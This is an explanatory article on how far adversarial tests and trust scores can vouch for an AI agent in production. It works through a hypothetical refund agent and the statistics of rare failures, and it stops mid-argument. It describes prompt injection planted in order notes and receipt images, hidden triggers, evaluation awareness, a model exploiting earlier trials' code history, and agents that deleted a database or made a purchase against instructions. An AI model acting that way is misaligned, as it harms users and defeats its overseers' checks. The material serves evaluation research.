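# Limits of adversarial evaluation and probabilistic trust scores as guarantees of AI agent behaviour in production

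## What agent tests and trust scores claim to show

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email, buying a ticket, editing a file or deleting a record. Companies usually test an agent before putting it into production, meaning live use on real systems. Part of that testing is adversarial evaluation, in which testers choose inputs to try to make the agent fail. Many testers then condense the results into a trust score, a number, grade or probability that other people use to decide whether to rely on the agent. Those people mostly want to predict how the agent will behave with future customers, and it is far from obvious how much a test result helps them do that.

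The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. The request covers systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system itself, and it notes that companies can deploy them with little or no human oversight. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) fairly replied that the term has no rigorous, settled definition yet. Still, NIST's working description is useful for testing because it treats the model and its scaffolding together as the thing under test. Adding a tool or rewriting the instructions therefore produces a different agent, which earlier test results don't cover.

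An agent's mistakes are actions, and some cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both as capable. A letter from the same group, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), points out that an ordinary accuracy figure counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. The group also used a language model to audit full records of runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

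In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants an AI agent to read complaints, look up orders and pay refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone. The agent has passed all 3,000 of its adversarial tests, and a testing firm has scored it 97 out of 100. It will handle 200,000 live requests a day, or 3,000 about every 22 minutes. What can its owner or a regulator conclude from these test results and this score?

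### How an adversarial evaluation runs

Testers start by listing possible failures. For the refund agent, these might include paying someone who is not the customer, paying more than $100, and revealing another customer's address. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives a typical list for regulated industries, which includes prompt injection (text planted to override the agent's instructions), requests for data the asker has no right to, attempts to talk the agent out of a compliance check, and attempts to get it to act beyond its authority. A failure that the testers don't list gets no scenario of its own and usually no check.

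Testers then run the agent through scenarios. In one, a customer insists that a manager has already approved $900. In another, the order notes that the agent reads contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account. People can write these attacks (called red teaming) or software can generate them, and a fixed list that testers run against each new agent is an attack suite. Mild scenarios are often the most revealing. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes probes for an agent that reports current weather. A request to schedule a meeting is plainly outside its scope, while a question about last winter's snowfall is also outside it but sounds like part of the job. Red Hat found that violations clustered around near misses like the snowfall question.

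A good suite also includes honest customers with valid claims, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass every attack test in the previous paragraph. An agent too confused to follow the attacker's instructions would pass many of them.

The testers then run the agent in a test environment, here a copy of the shop with made-up customers and a payment system that moves no money. A second language model often plays the customer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the terms most people use for this stage. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, including every tool call, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment, because in some internal tests Anthropic found its model Claude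 gaining an unfair advantage by examining the code history left from earlier trials.

One task can need many trials, because the same agent may pass it once and fail it the next time. If an agent succeeds on 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Because tests can be repeats, the total number of tests is hard to interpret on its own. "3,000 tests" might mean 3,000 different attacks run once each, or 100 attacks run 30 times each. The 100 repeated attacks would give good evidence about how the agent handles those attacks, but little about anything else.

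After the runs, a person, a program or another language model decides which of them count as failures. Programs are cheap to run and consistent but brittle, while a language model can grade free text but needs checking against human judgment. In an example refund test from Anthropic, a program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and a language model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. Where possible the grader should check the outcome, because a booking agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

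Graders make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, then 95% after researchers repaired the grading and the tasks and loosened the scaffolding. Somebody had a reason to look for the error because it lowered the model's score, but nobody has the same reason to look for runs that a grader wrongly passed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) says that a benchmark score shows that an agent received credit, but not whether it earned it.

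Last, the testers calculate the failure rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent does a specified wrong thing. The rate always describes a particular population of tasks. For the refund agent, it is 0 out of 3,000, and the population is attacks that somebody thought of. Most real customers don't attack the agent, so this result may understate its safety with ordinary customers. But the tests are harder than live traffic only in the ways the testers had in mind, and live traffic includes attackers with their own ideas and money to gain.

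### From counts to a trust score

A trust score usually starts with several component scores, one for each thing the testers care about. Each component $S_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, the weights add up to 1, and the total is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i S_i$$

Suppose the testing firm gave the refund agent 100 for resisting attacks, 95 for using its tools correctly and 95 for truthfully reporting what it had done, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total is 40 + 28.5 + 28.5 = 97. This is a weighted average, not a 97% chance of any outcome, and the agent lost all three points on tool use and reporting. A reader who sees only the total can't tell what it measures or where the agent lost points.

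The weights in a combined trust score reflect somebody's judgment about what matters. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) combine ten components this way in *AgentAudit* and describe their weights as defaults that still need empirical calibration. They also cap the total when certain components score very low, because an average can hide one severe failure behind nine good scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still average a high score.

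People then use these numbers to make decisions about agents. Tuan and Sanyal propose a gate that lets an agent into production if it passes at least 95% of its scenarios, blocks it below 80%, and sends everything in between to a human reviewer. If the scenarios resembled live requests, an agent that just cleared 95% would mishandle 10,000 of the shop's 200,000 requests a day. They probably don't, so the actual number could be higher or lower. The direction of the scale also varies between systems. In *KYA* (2026), higher scores mean more risk, and a loan-processing agent with a score of 61 falls in the band that calls for extra review.

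Developers are the first users of such numbers, and they can open the transcripts when a result looks odd. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also invited comment from readers further from the tests, namely business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who fit a bought system into a company's software. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) names regulators among the intended users of compliance scores, and argues that such a score needs a statement of its uncertainty. The evidence that insurers use evaluation results is thin. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asserts that these results increasingly inform underwriting, which may well be right, but that is one organisation's remark. A buyer or an underwriter who receives a one-page certificate for the refund agent has the 97 and perhaps the 3,000, but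 not the scenarios and graders on which both numbers depend, which stay with the testing firm.

### Estimate, bound, guarantee

People take agent test results and trust scores to mean at least three different things, and much of the trouble comes from confusing those meanings. The agent's failure rate, $p$, is the chance that it does the specified wrong thing on a task drawn at random from a stated population.

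An estimate is a best guess at $p$. The usual estimate from $k$ failures in $n$ runs is $k/n$, which is zero for the refund agent. If the true rate in production were 1 in 10,000, the agent would mishandle 20 requests a day; at 1 in a million, it would mishandle one every five days. The owner would run the business quite differently in these two cases, but the estimate is zero in both, so nobody should plan around it.

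A bound is a claim that $p$ is at most some number $u$, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. This is closer to what the owner needs, because she can multiply $u$ by 200,000 and decide whether she could accept the result. But the bound depends heavily on its assumptions about how the testers drew the tasks, whether the runs were independent, and whether the graders caught what they should have.

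A guarantee is the claim that the failure cannot happen on any task in the population, including tasks nobody ran. Passing tests can establish this only if the tests cover every case. A limit built into the system can also establish it. For example, if the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the agent cannot exceed that amount in any one refund, whatever a customer writes, as long as the payment software works and the agent has no other route to the money.

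Tuan and Sanyal make similar distinctions. In their ranking of methods, simulated tests yield statistical evidence but, as they state explicitly, no mathematical guarantee. A probabilistic form of model checking (a systematic analysis of an agent's possible runs up to a fixed length) yields bounds on a probability, and only the formal methods ranked above it yield proof. Their certificate nonetheless carries the word "Approved", which a busy reader will take to mean more than a pass rate. The benchmark consortium MLCommons (2026) has a similar difficulty in its draft scale of grades for agents. The first grade means that a system may be capable of solving the task, but the wording for the third is that the system "will not act outside its intended" task. Without further context, that wording reads as a guarantee, whatever evidence supports the grade.

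A test score can describe performance on the test itself or across a wider population. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test items are only a sample from that universe. For the refund agent, "no failures in these 3,000 runs" is a fact if the graders were right. Concluding that the agent will rarely fail on similar attacks requires an inference, and concluding that it will rarely fail with next month's customers requires a longer one, because those customers may not resemble the test.

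Official guidance offers limited help with that last step. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, published a best-practice document that excludes red-team testing, agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope, although the network adds that many of the practices carry over to agents. A developer who wants to argue for the longer inference can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The test results then become one of several premises, and a regulator can ask about the others as well.

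### Three kinds of surprise in production

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, write the dependence on live conditions as a formula:

$$T(a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{deploy}}}[m(a,s)]$$

Here $a$ is the agent, $s$ is a situation, and $P_{\text{deploy}}$ is the mix of situations in production. The term $m(a,s)$ is a list of measurements of the agent's behaviour in that situation, and $T(a)$ is the average of $m(a,s)$ over $P_{\text{deploy}}$. A test replaces $P_{\text{deploy}}$ with a mix that the testers assembled, which is narrower and often lacks the rare, damaging events. The difference between the two mixes is called distribution shift. A test can mislead through the range of situations it covers, their proportions, or its list of measurements.

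A known failure can turn up in an untested setting. For example, testers might hide instructions in order notes and find that the agent ignores them all. In production, a customer then attaches a photograph of a receipt with such an instruction printed on it, and the agent pays. The testers knew about prompt injection but had not tried it in an image. An extreme case is a trigger, a condition such as a particular phrase or date that switches on unsafe behaviour and is rare or absent in the test. The absence of a test could itself be a trigger. Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not this changes what it does.

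A known failure can also occur at an unexpected rate. Suppose the 3,000 tests included forty in which the payment system timed out, and the agent handled all forty correctly. If the agent actually pays twice after one timeout in 500, forty trials would very probably miss it. Then a fault at the payment provider causes 20,000 requests to time out, and about forty customers are refunded twice. The testers had listed both the setting and the failure, but they had the proportions wrong and ran too few trials with timeouts. In deployment simulation, a developer replays real conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. This can bring the proportions closer to those in production, but a shop launching its first refund agent has no such conversations to replay.

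The third possibility is a type of failure nobody had listed. Suppose the refund agent starts advising angry customers whose claims it must refuse to dispute the charge with their bank. It pays nobody, leaks nothing and stays polite, but the shop still loses the money, plus the bank's fees. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the graders have no check for this advice and would pass every run that contained it. Some of the 3,000 clean transcripts might already contain it, and someone reading them closely could notice. Otherwise, the shop depends on monitoring the live system and on reports from users, both of which Anthropic recommends alongside pre-release tests. Anthropic acknowledges that, with monitoring, problems reach users before the developer knows about them.

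## How much safety a run of passed tests can establish

The refund agent passed all 3,000 of its tests, so the usual estimate of its failure rate is zero. A more useful number is the highest true failure rate at which passing all 3,000 tests would not be surprising.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction $p$ of tasks and each test is an independent draw from those tasks. It passes one test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

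$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they have not yet seen a disastrous complication. They give the rule for $n$ above 30 because it overestimates the limit for shorter series. After ten tests without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 25.9%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports the same 25.9% for an AI agent with ten clean approvals.

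For the refund agent the ceiling is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 200,000 requests a day, that allows up to 200 failures a day. Lower ceilings quickly get expensive:

| Clean tests in a row | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures a day at that ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 0.1%. The figure of 200 failures a day is an upper bound at that confidence level, not the expected number, and the real number could be zero. One failure among the 3,000 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.16%, or roughly 316 failures a day.

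Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to public attack suites. AdvBench, a widely cited suite, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts the ceiling on the failure rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% of the time if the true rate were one in 100. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for detecting common harms but far too small for rare ones, and argues against critics who dismiss them altogether.

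How much safety a run of passed tests can establish depends on the number of tests, which developers sometimes leave out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines near-zero failure counts in developers' published evaluations and points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures when the number of tests and the rounding convention are missing.

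When a pass rate is required, testers can also report that they have too little data to decide. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates a confidence interval around an agent's pass rate and returns "pass" if the whole interval clears the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. An agent that passes 95 of 100 scenarios would meet the 95% threshold that Tuan and Sanyal proposed, but the result is inconclusive under this rule because the interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%.

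### From one action to a whole task

The 3,000 tests were whole refund requests, so the 0.1% ceiling applies to a whole request. If the testers had checked single actions instead, such as one database look-up or one payment, the ceiling would apply to each action. An agent that takes 50 independent actions per task, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, goes wrong somewhere in the task with probability

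$$1 - (1-0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

That is about 9,800 of the shop's daily requests. The independence assumption matters less here than elsewhere, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, no matter how the failures depend on one another. If failures cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, but the ones that do contain several mistakes.

*Scan the Skill* calculates that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate per action will fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. It advises operators to start from the number of failures they can accept over a quarter and work back to the number of tests they need. For example, holding a 50-action task to a 0.1% failure rate requires a rate of about 0.002% per action, which takes 150,000 single-action tests without a failure to establish.

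If testers add up separate 95% ceilings for different kinds of action, such as look-ups, payments and emails, the total is more pessimistic than a 95% ceiling should be, because the true failure rates are unlikely to all be at their ceilings at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this objection to the rule of three and warns that comparisons between options can become incoherent as a result. Testing whole tasks avoids the problem but costs more.

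### What the ceiling assumes

The 0.1% figure assumes that the testers drew the tests from the same mix of cases the agent handles in production, the tests were independent of each other, the agent has not changed since testing, and the grader caught every failure.

The assumption that the tests match the production mix is the one most likely to fail. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 tests included a photograph of a receipt, while 20% of live requests do. Only 30 clean tests then apply to requests with photographs, and the ceiling on their failure rate is about 9.5%. That would allow 3,800 failures a day on those requests alone. If none of the tests had included a photograph, they would give no ceiling for such requests. Kaur notes more generally that a clean result limits failures only on the mix that the testers sampled, and that without some further assumption the live rate could be almost anything.

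Kaur also measured one such gap. Prompts in two attack suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. This is weaker evidence than it looks because attack prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary questions. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison does not show how close the suites are to real attacks.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule of three to new situations instead of failures, which lets developers estimate how much of the production mix they have yet to see. If the agent faced no new decisions in the last 150 conversations, developers can be 95% confident that it will face one in fewer than 2% of future conversations. They have to restart the count when the mix of tasks changes.

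Testing also has to restart when the agent changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that fixing a fault may introduce a new and worse one. The program's earlier record is therefore weak evidence that the repaired version is reliable, and the repaired version needs a long run of its own. Editing an AI agent's instructions or replacing its underlying model raises the same doubt. Suppose the refund agent had failed four of its tests, and the developers rewrote its instructions until it passed all 3,000. The final result would also be 0 failures in 3,000 tests, but the tests would no longer be a fair sample because the developers had fitted the agent to them.

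Removing the human reviewer is a less obvious change. *Scan the Skill* considers agents that are allowed to act alone after collecting clean approvals from a reviewer. Their record measures how often they fail under review, but the operator needs to know how often they will fail without it.

As for the grader, one that notices only half of the failures doubles the ceiling, to 0.2%.

### Tests that resemble each other

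Testers usually build a suite of thousands of attacks from a modest number of templates, varying the names, amounts and wording. If the refund agent can resist one of 30 versions of "my manager already approved this", it can probably resist the other 29, so those tests add little information.

The standard correction uses the intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if the result on one version tells us nothing extra about the others, and 1 if all versions of a template pass or fail together. With $m$ versions per template, the effective number of independent tests is

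$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 3,000 tests came from 100 templates with 30 versions each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the suite provides as much evidence as about 194 independent tests. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%, or from 200 failures a day to around 3,000.

This is a fairly rough approximation. The formula corrects the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that using its result in the rule of three is only a heuristic. Kaur recommends a more principled method, a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template. For this example, it gives a ceiling of about 0.75%. Both ceilings are many times higher than 0.1%.

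When the agent passes every test, testers also cannot estimate $\rho$ from the results. They normally estimate it by comparing the variation between templates with the variation within them, and a perfect result has no variation of either kind. They have to use a value from an earlier version of the agent, or from a similar suite, and hope that it applies.

Measured correlations can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, has about 45 questions per rule on average. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. The correlation in a refund suite might be higher or lower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the correction that works directly from the scores, and recommends it whenever questions come in groups.

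Adding more versions of the same templates does little to make an accuracy estimate more precise. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) studied a mathematics benchmark with 100 templates and 20 versions of each. A model's accuracy in one language still had a standard error of 2.29 percentage points, and halving that error would have required roughly 400 templates. However, ten templates were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full set. A buyer may therefore be able to determine reliably which of two agents is better using a suite that is much too small to measure how often either one fails.

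Repeated attempts at the same test raise a similar problem. Kaur discusses a model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. A reader can therefore calculate the failure rate for prompts, but not for individual responses, which are what users receive.

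### Very reliable systems

Engineers met these limits in aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI agents existed. The arithmetic is the same when they count hours instead of tests. A system that fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to 5% at $t \approx 3/\lambda$. Civil aviation standards commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to establish that with 95% confidence by testing alone, or some 340,000 years for a single copy.

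Littlewood and Strigini show that requiring a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour isn't absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with 30-year lifetimes, that rate in one critical system still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000.

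They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep removing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from a real program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair, and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug would take around 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail.

The other is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the vote would fail only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The same problem arises when a second language model must approve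 an AI agent's refunds. The owner can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because a story that fools one model may well fool the other.

The same problem arises in testing self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require around 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison.

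The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, but testing an agent can be much faster than testing a car because testers can run thousands of copies of the refund agent at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged two decades later that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubts then shift to whether the simulation and the grader are trustworthy. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

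To put a ceiling of one in a million on an agent's failure rate for refund requests, a company would need to run 3 million tests without a failure. A large company could probably pay for that, but it would find it much harder to come up with 3 million tests that are not variations on a few hundred templates.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

The rule of three ignores everything the owner knows apart from the test results. Bayesian methods bring the rest in. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini (in their 1993 paper) give a formula for the probability that a system survives a further period $t$ after running for a period $t_0$ without failure:

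$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the prior. Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ represents complete ignorance and reduces the formula to $t_0/(t_0+t)$, which gives a system a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If we count requests instead of hours, the refund agent has a 50% chance of getting through another 3,000 requests, or about 22 minutes of live traffic. Its chance of getting through the whole first day is 3,000/203,000, about 1.5%.

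This is too pessimistic, because nobody is completely ignorant about a product they have built. The owner might argue that her other evidence is worth 300,000 clean requests and set $b$ to 300,000, which raises the chance of a clean first day to 60.2%. Without the 3,000 tests it would have been 60.0%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing at a larger scale. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it beforehand.

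Such a strong prior could come from the record of similar products, or of the same developers and methods. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this record is usually short and that engineers have no good measure of similarity between programs. If ten earlier products all met their target, and the owner began with no opinion, the probability that the next one meets it is 11/12. That is encouraging, but a 1/12 chance of missing the target is high for a critical system. The prior could also come from the structure of the system and from mathematical proofs about it, which depend on how well the formal description matches reality. Littlewood and Strigini judge that combining several sources helps, but not dramatically.

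The form of the prior matters as well as its strength. Two engineers might each give the refund agent a 50% chance of having no flaw that could make it pay the wrong person. The first expects such a flaw, if present, to show up in 1% of tests, so 3,000 clean tests leave her almost certain that there is none. The second expects it to show up in one test in 100,000, so the same results raise his confidence from 50% to only 50.7%. The tests cannot show which of them is right about the flaw. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good engineering practice often supports the claim that a system has no faults better than it supports a claim about any particular failure rate, and that analysts should treat the two claims separately.

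Defenders of informative priors reply that a neutral prior is also a choice, and different neutral priors give different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that a cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is a fair criticism of treating the 0.1% ceiling as a forecast, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to rely on a prior chosen by the company selling the agent.

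Kaur uses Bayesian reasoning to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a system is equally likely to have an unacceptable failure rate or an acceptable rate half that size. The regulator also considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, the system must pass 915 tests without a failure before release is worthwhile. If it is 0.01%, the system must pass 92,097.

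Better tests can lower these numbers. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds that much when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. But a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones gives much weaker evidence when it fails, even though it breaks unsafe systems just as often. These percentages are hypothetical. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe systems, testers have to try the attack on a system they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing so. An attack campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

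### Conformal prediction

The methods so far judge an agent as it stands. Conformal prediction tunes a safeguard around the agent until errors are rare enough on average. Suppose the shop has software that gives each proposed refund a risk score and sends refunds above a threshold to a human. The owner wants unreviewed wrong payments on at most 1% of requests. She collects 999 past requests for which staff have established the right answer, and looks for the highest threshold at which

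$$\frac{\text{unreviewed wrong payments} + 1}{999 + 1} \le 1\%$$

This allows nine wrong payments among the 999. The added 1 accounts for the next request possibly going wrong. If all 1,000 requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probabilities, the chance of an unreviewed wrong payment on the next request is at most 1%. The guarantee holds even if the risk score is poor, because a poor score just sends more refunds to humans.

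This guarantee is valid for the average, which can hide large differences between groups. The rate might be 0.5% for 95% of customers and 10.5% for the remaining 5%, who perhaps write in another language. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that easy prompts can get more protection than promised and hard ones less. A finite sample cannot provide an exact guarantee for each individual input without strong assumptions. Exchangeability also fails when customers or attackers change their behaviour. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that, for free-form text, the bottleneck is often deciding which outputs were correct.

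Several recent papers apply the method to agents. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) controls the risk of tool calls separately for each role, so that a good overall average can't hide a bad result in one role. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) keeps a set of actions whose probability is above a cut-off, and adjusts the cut-off as results come in. Its coverage guarantee is asymptotic, meaning coverage approaches the target over a long run, so the shop would have no guarantee for its first day. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many times a model can respond before an unsafe response appears. It aims for lower bounds that hold 90% of the time, which leaves one in ten too optimistic.

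Conformal methods also need many labelled examples to bound the rate of rare failures. With 3,000 labelled requests and no errors, the lowest average error rate the formula can guarantee is 1/3,001. At 200,000 requests a day, that rate still allows about 67 wrong payments daily.

### Checking results repeatedly

The rule of three assumes that the testers fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, they look at results as they arrive and decide whether to continue. Suppose an agent fails one task in 1,000, and its developer runs 3,000 tests. After any failure, the developer makes a cosmetic change and runs 3,000 fresh tests. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of finishing with no failures. Over 20 attempts, the developer has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run to advertise.

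Sequential methods account for testers checking the results repeatedly. Many of them use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the refund agent's failure rate is 0.1% or more. The gambler starts with $1. After each clean test her money is multiplied by 0.9995/0.999, a gain of about 0.05%, and after each failure she loses half of it. If the failure rate is 0.1% or more, she can't expect to profit, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. So if she reaches $20, the testers can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence, no matter how often they checked the results.

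She reaches that point after about 5,990 clean tests, roughly twice as many as the rule of three requires. In return, she can continue after a failure, though she needs about 1,385 further clean tests to win back the money she lost. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the general result that such a bet stays valid even if the decision to stop depends on everything seen so far, whereas an ordinary significance test does not. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to audits in which the auditor also chooses the next test based on earlier results.

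*E-valuator* (2025) uses e-values to monitor agents as they work. After each step of a task, a second program scores how well the agent is doing. The monitor compares how likely those scores are in failed runs with how likely they are in successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio gets high enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers false alarms. With a 5% setting, at most 5% of successful runs will ever trigger one. Both likelihoods must be estimated from past runs, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than exactly.

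A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the limit on false alarms, so the shop can't use that limit to judge how many wrong refunds get through. A buyer could easily mistake the limit for a promise to catch failures. At the 5% setting, the monitor might still interrupt up to 10,000 correct refunds a day.

The shop could also run the gambler's bet on live requests after release, so that it no longer had to worry about whether the tests matched the production mix. At 200,000 requests a day, 5,990 arrive in about 43 minutes. But staff would have to check whether the agent had handled each one correctly, and someone who has received another customer's refund is unlikely to report it. The result would also apply only to the period they checked, so it would not cover a new kind of fraud that began the following month.

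## Mathematical limits on testing an agent from outside

The 0.1% ceiling on the refund agent's failure rate holds only if the tests resemble live requests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, drops that assumption and calculates how far off a tester's estimate can then be. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as buyers and outside auditors usually do. The theorems concern models that answer single inputs, but they apply to an agent if we treat a whole refund request as the input and everything the agent does about it as the output.

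### Two agents that give the same answers

Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check whenever a request includes a photograph of a receipt, and handles every other request properly. The photograph is then a trigger, and Srivastava's results depend on three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger.
- $\delta$ (delta) is the share of production inputs that contain it.
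- $L$, the loss gap, is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we count every skipped check as a failure, this agent fails on all photographs and nothing else, so $L = 1$.

Suppose a second agent is identical except that it also handles photographs properly, and a tester receives one of the two without knowing which. Until a test includes a photograph, both agents produce the same transcripts, so no analysis of those transcripts can distinguish them. The chance that $m$ random tests contain no photograph is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. In production the safe agent never fails, while the other fails at a rate of $\delta L$, so any single estimate of the failure rate made from those transcripts is off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them.

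For a tester who draws $m$ tests at random from a fixed pool, Srivastava proves that

$$\text{worst-case expected error} \ge \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

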